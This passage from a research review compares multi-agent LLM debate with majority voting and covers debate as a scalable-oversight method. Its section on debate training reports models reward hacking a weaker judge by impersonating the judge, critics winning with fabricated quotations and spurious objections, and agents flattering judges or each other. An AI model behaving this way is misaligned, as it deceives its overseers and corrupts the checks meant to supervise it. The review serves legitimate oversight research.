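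The paper's own method does break the symmetry. A leader answers first, and consults other agents one at a time only if the token probabilities of its answer suggest that it was unsure. Only the leader revises its answer, so the condition for the martingale theorem generally fails. But that doesn't make the leader's belief move towards the truth, as the example of three agents in a line shows.

A further theorem in the paper puts the gain in accuracy over the leader's first answer at no less than

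P(unsure) × ρ × δ

Here ρ is the chance that a consulted agent gives a helpful response when the leader is unsure, and δ is how much such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, gets a helpful response half the time, and gains 30 points when it does, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. The theorem assumes that δ is positive and that unhelpful responses do no harm on average. It also compares the method with a single answer, so the gain could be smaller than the gain from a vote even if both assumptions hold.

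## The case that debaters should compete before a judge

Debate began as a way for people to tell whether an answer is right when the system that gave it knows more than they do. Both views so far treat it instead as a way to get more right answers out of a model. A vote among copies of a model is little help in checking an answer, because the copies can all be wrong in the same way. Irving and colleagues proposed making the copies opponents, so that each has a reason to show the judge what is wrong with the other's answer.

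### The 2018 game

Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent can gain only what the other loses. A single model plays both sides over many games, and training rewards it for winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination or think of the passport problem, because the agent who would otherwise lose has a reason to bring it up. Alice can't switch her answer to Hawaii, since Bali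 was already enough to defeat Alaska.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth, and a judge can supervise agents far more capable than itself. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Counting prime numbers shows how a judge could catch a more capable debater in a lie. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500, and the judge can't count them. The judge asks her how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had given the right total and answered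 truthfully, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

The general version comes from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. If one agent gives an answer x to a question q, the judge can only check whether x looks right. If an opponent can reply with any objection y, the test becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means there is an answer x that the judge, H, still accepts after hearing any objection y. With more turns, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes perfect play, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later showed that, for problems with a suitable protocol, the agent arguing for the right answer can expect the higher reward even with limited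 computing time.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports results from only one experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. Having to commit to an answer made lying much harder, but agents in a consensus debate make no such commitment because they are supposed to change their answers.

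Irving and colleagues also considered a more cooperative game that would reward both agents for being honest. They rejected it because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the agents could collude by telling lies that fit together.

### What consensus debate leaves out

An agent in the 2018 game wins by exposing an error in the other's case, but it gains nothing by doing so in a consensus debate. In the concert problem, the agent with the right answer, 40, gave it up for the other's 38.4. If the two had been competing, it would have lost by giving in. Its best move would have been to show the judge that adding 20% to 38.4 gives about 46, not the concertgoer's estimate of 48.

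Competition can also keep someone arguing for an unpopular answer. If four of five agents in a consensus debate make the same mistake, the fifth reads four wrong solutions and may give in, leaving nobody to argue for the right answer. In a competitive debate between the same two answers, each answer has one advocate and the same number of words, however many agents started with it. This works only if the rules assign the sides. In the 2018 version, both agents may choose the same wrong answer, which leaves the right one without an advocate.

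In a consensus debate, the agents that wrote the answers also choose between them. If three copies of a model all leave out the restart of Carla's download, they agree at once and the debate ends. A judge has no answer of its own to defend, although one built on the same model might make the same mistake.

Competitive debate can also make errors easier to find in the transcript. Du and colleagues' agents sometimes assured each other that a wrong answer was right, so a failed debate could read just like a successful one. In a competitive debate on the concert problem, one agent would end up defending 40 and the other 38.4, so a reader would know which step to check.

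Consensus debate has no reward, committed advocates or outside judge because it is designed for the agents to reach a common answer themselves. There was no guarantee that the transcript would contain a warning, but consensus agents are free to keep disagreeing, and it would be informative if they did. Debaters with assigned sides disagree about every question, including easy ones, so the warning has to come from the judge's remaining doubt. The hope that debaters will win by exposing real errors also depends on the judge being able to tell real errors from invented ones.

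Leaving these things out was consistent with Du and colleagues' goal, which was to get more accurate answers. They never claimed that their method would let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Judges who know less than the debaters

The best-known evidence for competition comes from a reading test. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a model a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each copy argued for one of the answers over three rounds. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the arguments, including any quotations, after a program had checked the quotations against the text.

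They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help given to the judge | AI judges (% right) | Human judges (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

A consultant defending the wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. The most common reason human judges made errors in consultancy was that they failed to draw out such passages.

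Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Human judges were also more accurate when they were confident. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of debates, and they were right in 94% of those.

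These results depended on the checked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a debater could otherwise make up a story in which its answer was right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, including some in which the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but they consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. A tougher test is whether the judge does better with a debate than when answering alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest did. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

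- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was less accurate with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, was also less accurate with debate.

Much of the gain in the reading test therefore probably came from passing on information rather than from refuting lies.

Competition had a clearer benefit when the model chose its own side. Kenton and colleagues studied debates in which one debater defended the answer the model would have given anyway. The judge was much better at spotting wrong answers in these debates than in consultancy, where no opponent challenged them, but it also rejected somewhat more right answers.

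*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them.

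Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The result also isn't strong evidence for a zero-sum contest, because the critic was free to agree and both sides could win. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

### Human judges with opinions of their own

Real judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Each judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds and judged the claim again. The study included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

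Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's main advantage was that it less often led judges to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only about half the time. Skeptical judges ended up 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

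A larger study gives weaker support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only about 90 people in the group, its final score isn't reliably above that level.

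AI judges varied widely on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges confer after the debate, but this didn't make the human groups more accurate. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to start from a false belief, had to agree on a verdict. The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief. Competition between debaters may therefore help little if the judges then have to reach a consensus.

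### Competition during training

These experiments all prompted existing models to compete, whereas the 2018 proposal was a way of training them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate as a training method. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned both to solve hard mathematics problems and to criticize solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and gave eight verdicts. If six favored the solution, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

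Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

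In preliminary runs, debates did no better than training without a critic if they allowed draws or if the critic wasn't learning. This suggests that competition mattered, not just a second opinion. But the evidence so far covers only mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer.

### Winning without being right

Critics can also win by fooling the judge. In the training experiment, one prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Late in training, it rarely confirmed them, because it was rewarded only when the solver lost. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques that won almost every debate. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think training of this kind will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless something restricts them. They also describe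 work by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

A word limit is only a partial solution, since it can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Irving and colleagues had warned that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, so a false statement that matches their views could survive any rebuttal.

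Debaters are also poor at recognizing when they are losing. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates between different models and privately asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of at least 75%, though only one could win. Even models that debated copies of themselves, and were told their chance was exactly 50%, raised their estimates to 57.1% on average. This is a problem for the vacation example, where the debate ends when the losing agent resigns. An overconfident debater would keep arguing, so the judge can't treat its persistence as a sign that the question is still open.

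Models also argue better for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and treated an answer as a belief if the model gave it consistently. The models won more often when they defended their own beliefs. This helps the judge when those beliefs are true. But a model that is convinced of a wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, because neither is lying.

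When the models could choose a side and had a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often took the judge's side instead of their own. Competition may therefore just make models sycophantic toward the judge instead of toward the other agents. GPT-5, comparing individual arguments without knowing the models' beliefs, rated the ones that went against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so better writing wasn't a sign of sincerity either.

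## Does debate beat voting at equal cost?

When researchers give both methods the same number of model calls or tokens, a vote among independent answers usually does at least as well as a consensus debate. A few recent studies find debate slightly ahead, and part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure compute.

### The same number of answers

Huang and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' GSM8K experiment on the full test set, with the same prompts, three agents, two rounds and an early version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The answer counts in the table include the agents' first answers.

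| Number of answers | Vote (% right) | Debate (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Voting over six independent answers instead of three raised accuracy by 2.8 points, while using the three extra answers for an exchange in a debate raised it by only 0.7. Three more independent answers added another 2.9 points, but a second exchange added nothing. With nine answers, voting led debate by 5.2 points, nearly four standard errors, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. Voting's 2.1-point lead with six answers is less certain.

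Huang and colleagues concluded that this kind of debate is another way to make several answers consistent, in which the models settle on an answer themselves instead of having their answers counted. Another experiment in the paper suggests why they might do this badly. When GPT-4 reviewed its own GSM8K answers without outside information, its score fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two reviews. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed its answer, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model that can't tell whether its own solution is right may also struggle to pick the right one out of three, although comparing solutions could be easier than judging one alone.

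Choi and colleagues studied debate more widely, using five agents on seven tests. Their comparison favors debate because it allows debate more model calls. The vote counts only the agents' first answers, which take five calls, while the best debate for each model added two further rounds, for a total of 15.

| Average over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B (% right) | Llama-3.1-8B (% right) |
|---|---|---|
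| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote among five answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

These are the best of nine debate setups, which differed in whose answers each agent read and in the number of rounds. With Qwen, six of the nine averaged below a single answer, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beats a single agent. With Llama, three did, and in all three a central agent merged the others' answers.

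The Qwen averages probably overstate the advantage of voting. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99.0% and the best debate setup 76.0%. On GSM8K, the vote scored 94.0% and the same debate setup 88.7%. These are the two tests with numerical answers, and errors in extracting the final answer may have lowered the debate scores. On the five multiple-choice tests, the same debate setup averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote averaged 66.1% on the multiple-choice tests and debate 64.6%. These results suggest that debate and voting were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions, but debate needed three times as many calls.

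The results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, while both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag.

### Better instructions instead of more calls

A debate can also look useful because the agents started with a poor prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, compared a single ChatGPT-3.5 agent with several kinds of discussion on mathematics, commonsense and logic questions. With only the question in the prompt, one agent averaged 67.4% and a three-agent debate 71.7%. When the prompt also contained a worked example, the single agent rose to 75.4%, ahead of the debate at 73.9% and of the best discussion method at 74.5%. (The paper prints 75.63% for the single agent, but its three scores average 75.36%.)

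Wang and colleagues didn't include voting in their comparison. Two of their three tests also had only 100 questions, so the small gaps between the methods given the worked example are not enough to rank them. But adding that one example to the prompt improved a single agent's answers more than the eight extra calls of a typical three-agent debate did.

In the logic questions, the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given a set of premises. The better prompts explained the difference between "false" and "unknown", which the model often confuses without an explanation. Huang and colleagues found something similar when a model revised its own text in a constrained writing task. In the original study, revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revision lowered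 the score to 75.1%.

The same problem complicates the broadest of these evaluations. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five debate methods on nine tests with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They set each debate to about six calls. None of the methods significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test.

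Voting did better still, beating Du and colleagues' debate method with GPT-4o-mini on six of the seven tests that allow a vote. On MMLU, for example, voting scored 82.1% and debate 74.7%. Debate won only on a set of harder mathematics problems, by 75.4% to 74.0%. Zhang and colleagues write that this debate method did worse than a single step-by-step answer on all nine tests, but in their own results it was ahead on both mathematics tests and level on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

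However, the prompts for the single answer and the vote included an instruction to think step by step, and the prompts for Du and colleagues' method did not. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a plain prompt, 74.7% when agents with plain prompts debated, and 80.7% when it answered once, step by step. Debate therefore raised accuracy by about 9 points over the same prompt, while the instruction raised it by about 15 with a fraction of the compute. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the instruction also improved debates, so the large gap on MMLU is partly due to the difference in prompts.

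In one of their published debates, three agents were asked what someone feels when having fun. Two answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter", all without giving any reasoning. After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority went from "pleasure" to "laughter". With no reasoning to check, each agent found a way to justify the other answer.

Increasing the number of agents from three to nine, or the number of rounds from two to four, rarely changed the outcome. Multiple agents clearly helped on one programming test, where a method called AgentVerse scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for a single answer. However, AgentVerse runs the programs and shows the agents the results, which they would not see in a vote or an ordinary debate.

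### Settings that work on one test and fail on the next

Debate might have done better in these experiments with better settings. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Should we be going MAD?* by varying the number of agents, the number of rounds and the prompts. They used GPT-3.5 on seven tests that ranged from medical exams to chess. When each method used its best settings for each test, Du and colleagues' debate method beat self-consistency on two tests, tied on two and lost on three.

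Choosing the best settings after seeing the scores inflates every method's reported accuracy, especially when the scores vary a lot. Smit and colleagues therefore also chose the settings on some tests and measured accuracy on a similar held-out test. On the medical tests, the best methods were self-consistency and Medprompt, which adds worked examples and shuffles the answer options before voting. On the general reasoning tests, only self-consistency and one debate method did better than a single agent.

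The debate method Multi-Persona has an "angel" agent, a "devil" agent that is supposed to disagree, and a judge. With its original prompts, it was the worst method on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Smit and colleagues then added an instruction to agree with the other agent 90% of the time, which made it the best method, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt.

It is the best result for debate in the study, but Smit and colleagues had found the helpful range of agreement on 376 questions from the same dataset, so the setting may be partly tuned to those questions. The setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to the open model Mixtral 8x7B. On 50 arithmetic puzzles designed so that the obvious answer is wrong, accuracy was higher when the devil disagreed. The right amount of agreement seems to depend on whether the first answer is likely to be right, which a user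 usually doesn't know.

Spending more on debate didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On 500 reading comprehension questions, self-consistency cost $7.50 and got 46% right. ChatEval, another debate method, cost $6 to $12 depending on its settings and got 41% to 45% right.

### What agents give up to read

Nguyen and colleagues matched tokens instead of calls, so that reading counted too. If an agent has W tokens for reading and writing together and belongs to a group of n agents, it can write at most

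W − q − (n − 1)m − c

tokens. Here q is the length of the question, m the average length of another agent's message, and c a small overhead. A voter reads no messages, so it can write W − q − c.

Suppose the allowance is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 100 and each message 300. Ignoring the overhead, each of five voters can write 1,900 tokens, but each of five debaters can write only 700. Whether this matters depends on how long the solutions need to be. Let p be the model's accuracy with unlimited room to write, and φ the fraction of p that it reaches with the room it has. In this theory, debate can beat a vote among the same number of agents only if reading raises p by an amount Δp that satisfies

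Δp × φ(debater) > p × (φ(voter) − φ(debater))

Suppose p is 80%, and the model reaches 99% of p with 1,900 tokens and 92% of p with 700. Reading the other solutions then has to raise p from 80% to about 86% to break even.

The experiments tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters in 980 combinations of model, test, allowance and group size. Voting scored at least as high as debate in 93% of the combinations, though many of those results were near-ties. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%. A single agent did at least as well as the debating group in 47%.

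The advantage of voting shrank as the token limit grew. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it was 42 points at 1,200 tokens and less than one point at 6,000. The 42-point gap mainly reflects agents running out of tokens before they could finish a solution. Higher limits are a better test of discussion because the tokens used for reading hardly matter there, so even a small benefit should put debate ahead, but debate only matched voting. Nguyen and colleagues also measured directly how much an agent gained from reading another's solution, and found small effects that were sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

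### Results that favor discussion

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a different conclusion with a larger open model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They tried many versions of each method, costing up to about 20 times as much as one answer. The best version of each scored as follows:

- A single answer was right 64.3% of the time.
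- A vote among 10 answers reached 68.7%.
- A debate among four agents with two layers of answers reached 70.0%.
- A method called mixture-of-agents, with five copies of the model and four layers, reached 71.4%.

In a mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model write solutions. The copies in the next layer read all of them and write improved ones, and a final copy merges the last layer's solutions into one answer. This resembles consensus debate, but each copy sees only the previous layer's solutions, and the final answer doesn't come from a vote.

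The vote stopped improving at around 10 answers, so a larger vote probably wouldn't have caught up. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting when the budget is at most three times the cost of a single answer. Mixture-of-agents achieved most of its gain by about five times the cost of a single answer. Debate improved with up to four agents, then got worse with more, and always scored best with two rounds.

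The evidence for debate in particular is weak. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over voting could easily be luck. Picking the highest score from several versions of a method also slightly exaggerates its accuracy. The 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents is more persuasive, though not conclusive. Wunderlich and colleagues point out that similar patterns appeared on a second test and with a smaller model.

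Part of the difference from earlier studies comes from their use of estimated running time as the measure of compute. A model writes tokens one by one but can read them in parallel. With their formulas and hardware figures, reading a token takes roughly a twelfth as long as writing one, so the extra reading in a debate adds little time. Nguyen and colleagues count both equally, and their agents lose a token of reasoning for every token they read. They attribute the opposite result to this, since each agent in the study by Wunderlich and colleagues had its own space for reading and writing.

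The right measure of cost depends on how the model is run. Someone who runs it on their own hardware cares about time and memory. Someone who pays a provider per token may be charged as much for input tokens as for output tokens, as was the case for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's service in March 2026.

The questions can't explain much of the difference, because Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on MMLU-Pro and found that voting scored 3.5 points higher than Du and colleagues' debate. The prompts may explain more. Wunderlich and colleagues told the model to think step by step in every method, so the prompts didn't put debate at a disadvantage.

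For many users, the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, no method reached 53%, even when it cost more than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that debate beat voting at a similar number of calls. They compared a vote among 20 answers with a debate among four agents, with its answer chosen by majority vote after the third exchange. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate scored 74.8% to voting's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B, another small open model.

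Most of the Qwen lead comes from 60 questions on a moral subject, where the vote got 30% right and debate 50%, a difference of 12 questions. Over the other seven sets, the lead is 0.8 points, down from 3.2 over all eight. With OLMo, debate gained on computer science, accounting and some other subjects but lost on both sets of mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues write that their results don't imply that debate is generally better than voting. The results suggest that debate can beat a large vote on some subjects, particularly where the most common answer is wrong.

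### Holding a debate only when it might help

Debating every question wastes most of the computation, because most first answers are either already right or wrong in a way that debate doesn't fix. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) counted how often a form of debate with opposing roles and a judge turned a single agent's wrong answer into a right one (a helpful flip) and how often it did the reverse (a harmful flip).

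| | MedQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (% right) | 76.6 | 86.8 | 71.3 |
| Debate (% right) | 81.9 | 89.5 | 76.4 |
| Tokens for one answer | 653 | 764 | 618 |
| Tokens for a debate | 4,034 | 3,348 | 3,446 |
| Helpful flips (% of questions) | 11.9 | 6.9 | 19.1 |
| Harmful flips (% of questions) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 14.0 |

If a system could tell in advance which questions debate would help with, it would get 88.5% of the MedQA questions right while debating only 11.9% of them. It would be 6.6 points more accurate than always debating and would use about 1,100 tokens per question, roughly a quarter as many.

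The simplest approach, used by a method called DOWN, is to hold a debate only if the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. Fan and colleagues found this unreliable because wrong answers often came with high confidence. The threshold also has to be tuned on questions with known answers. Fan and colleagues' own system instead asks one agent to answer, argue for a plausible alternative and state its confidence in both. A small classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words and readability, to decide whether to hold a debate. They report that the system used up to 92% fewer tokens and improved accuracy by up to 13.5%. Those are the best cases across six tests and several rival methods, so typical gains are smaller.

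Disagreement among the first answers is another possible trigger. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, studied it with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. They compared a single answer, a vote among three answers and a two-agent debate with a moderator, limiting each method to 960 output tokens in total. Debate beat the vote in two of the four combinations of model and test and lost in the other two. One of the wins, with Ministral on GSM8K, is weak evidence for debate because the vote did unusually badly there and a single answer beat both methods.

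The more useful finding is about where debate helped. These are the results for Llama on 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages:

| Llama's first three answers | Questions | Vote's errors that debate fixed | Vote's right answers that debate lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tendency was weaker with Ministral, where debate fixed 14 errors and lost 9 right answers. Debating only in these cases got 45.0% right with Llama, compared with 43.7% for always debating. With Ministral it got 50.7%, compared with 49.0% for always voting. Neither gain is statistically significant.

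The trigger misses most of the cases where debate would help. Debate fixed 47 errors for Llama, 31 of them on questions where at least two of the three answers agreed. All three agreed on 17 of those, though the abstract describes all 31 as unanimous. On the same questions, debate changed 35 right answers to wrong ones. A rule based only on the amount of disagreement can't separate the answers debate fixes from the ones it spoils.

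Hu and colleagues tried to decide when to debate by asking Llama for one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong, and whether to change or keep the answer. Llama replied that it would change all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The prompt may have pushed it towards changing, but either way the replies were useless for deciding when to debate because they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

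Selective debate does save money. At the prices in the paper, voting on 10,000 of these questions costs about $13 and debating all of them about $32. Voting on all of them and then debating the quarter on which the three answers differ would cost about $21. (Hu and colleagues estimate $16, but they assume 3.6 calls per question, and a three-call vote followed by a seven-call debate on a quarter of the questions averages about 4.8.)

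A fairer test would spend the same money on more votes. When all three answers differ, there is no majority, so it is unsurprising that voting got only 16% of those questions right and that seven further calls helped. Seven more independent answers might also have produced a majority, but Hu and colleagues didn't try this.

### Current reasoning models

Few of the small or older models in these tests are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Wunderlich and colleagues list the lack of such models as a limitation of their study. No published study appears to compare consensus debate with voting at equal cost on a current frontier reasoning model.

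The closest evidence on this question comes from a small experiment in *The Cost of Consensus*, which used Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The model changed between 2.2% and 6.1% of its answers during debates, while ordinary models of similar size changed between 42% and 90%. On one test, a vote among ten first answers was right 73.6% of the time, and at least one of the ten was right on 75.0% of the questions, so choosing perfectly among them would have gained only 1.4 points. After the debate, at least one agent was right on only 73.0% of the questions, so the group's final answers must have been less accurate than the vote. Debate did improve accuracy on another test. On the GSM-Hard problems, it used 12.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

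If frontier models behave the same way, debate will help little on questions where their answers are already stable. It could help more on harder problems, where copies of a strong model still reach different answers. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation helped most in relative terms on the questions that Llama 3.1 70B seldom solved, raising accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%. But that gain is an average over voting, self-revision, debate and mixture-of-agents, so it doesn't show which method makes the best use of the computation.

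## When an agent changes its answer, what changed it?

When an agent changes its answer during a debate, the change may count for discussion or against it, depending on the cause. There are four main possibilities:

- Another agent's argument exposed a mistake in its reasoning.
- Most of the other agents gave a different answer, and it joined them regardless of their reasons.
- It deferred to an agent that sounded sure of itself.
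- It got a second try at the question, and would have answered differently even if it had read nothing.

Only joining the majority and deferring to a confident agent count as conformity. Transcripts rarely show what caused a change, because an agent that switches usually writes a justification for its new answer whatever the cause. The better experiments therefore remove the arguments, the other agents' answers, or both, and count how many answers still change.

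### Right answers that agents give up

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job. A sycophantic debater gives up a right answer to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats a well-phrased argument without checking it.

Yao and colleagues looked at debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right, and counted how many ended with at least one agent wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the share was 86% with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and 49% with three. They call this outcome "disagreement collapse", but it includes debates in which the agents still disagreed at the end, so the figures overstate how often agents gave in.

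To measure sycophancy, GPT-5-mini rated each reply from 0 to 100 for how far the agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Agents with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating instructions list changing a response to match other agents, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that switches often therefore tends to get a high rating, and it also has more chances to abandon a right answer.

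*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the accuracy of the agents' vote before and after two rounds of debate. The study ran ten teams of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tests. The vote was less accurate after the debate in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and test, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On that test, the accuracy of three copies of Llama fell from 63.0% to 58.6%, while that of three copies of GPT-4o-mini fell less, from 75.6% to 74.8%.

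Agents also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones. This is partly because a model that starts out right on three quarters of the questions has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to correct. The lower accuracy of the votes is better evidence that the debates did harm.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and the risk fell as more agents agreed with them. Pressure from the agents who disagreed could explain this, but so could the difficulty of the questions. A right answer that nobody else gave is often an answer to a hard question, and the agent may have reached it partly by luck, so it might well have changed on a second try without any pressure. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to have agents reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer.

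### Ten agents, together and alone

*The Cost of Consensus* includes this control and adds another. Ten copies of a small model answer a question and then revise their answers twice. (The paper calls this three rounds because it counts the first answers as one.) What they read before revising depends on the condition:

- In a debate, each agent reads the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The prompt warns that they may be wrong.
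- An agent revising alone gets the same kind of prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing from the others.
- In the third condition, each agent reads reasoning about unrelated problems. This shows whether a longer prompt is enough to change answers.

The ten agents decide the final answer by vote in every condition. The last two columns of the table show the average share of agents whose final answer was the most common one. MMLU-Hard consists of MMLU questions on five difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic.

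| | Debate (% right) | Alone (% right) | Unrelated text (% right) | Agreement, debate (%) | Agreement, alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
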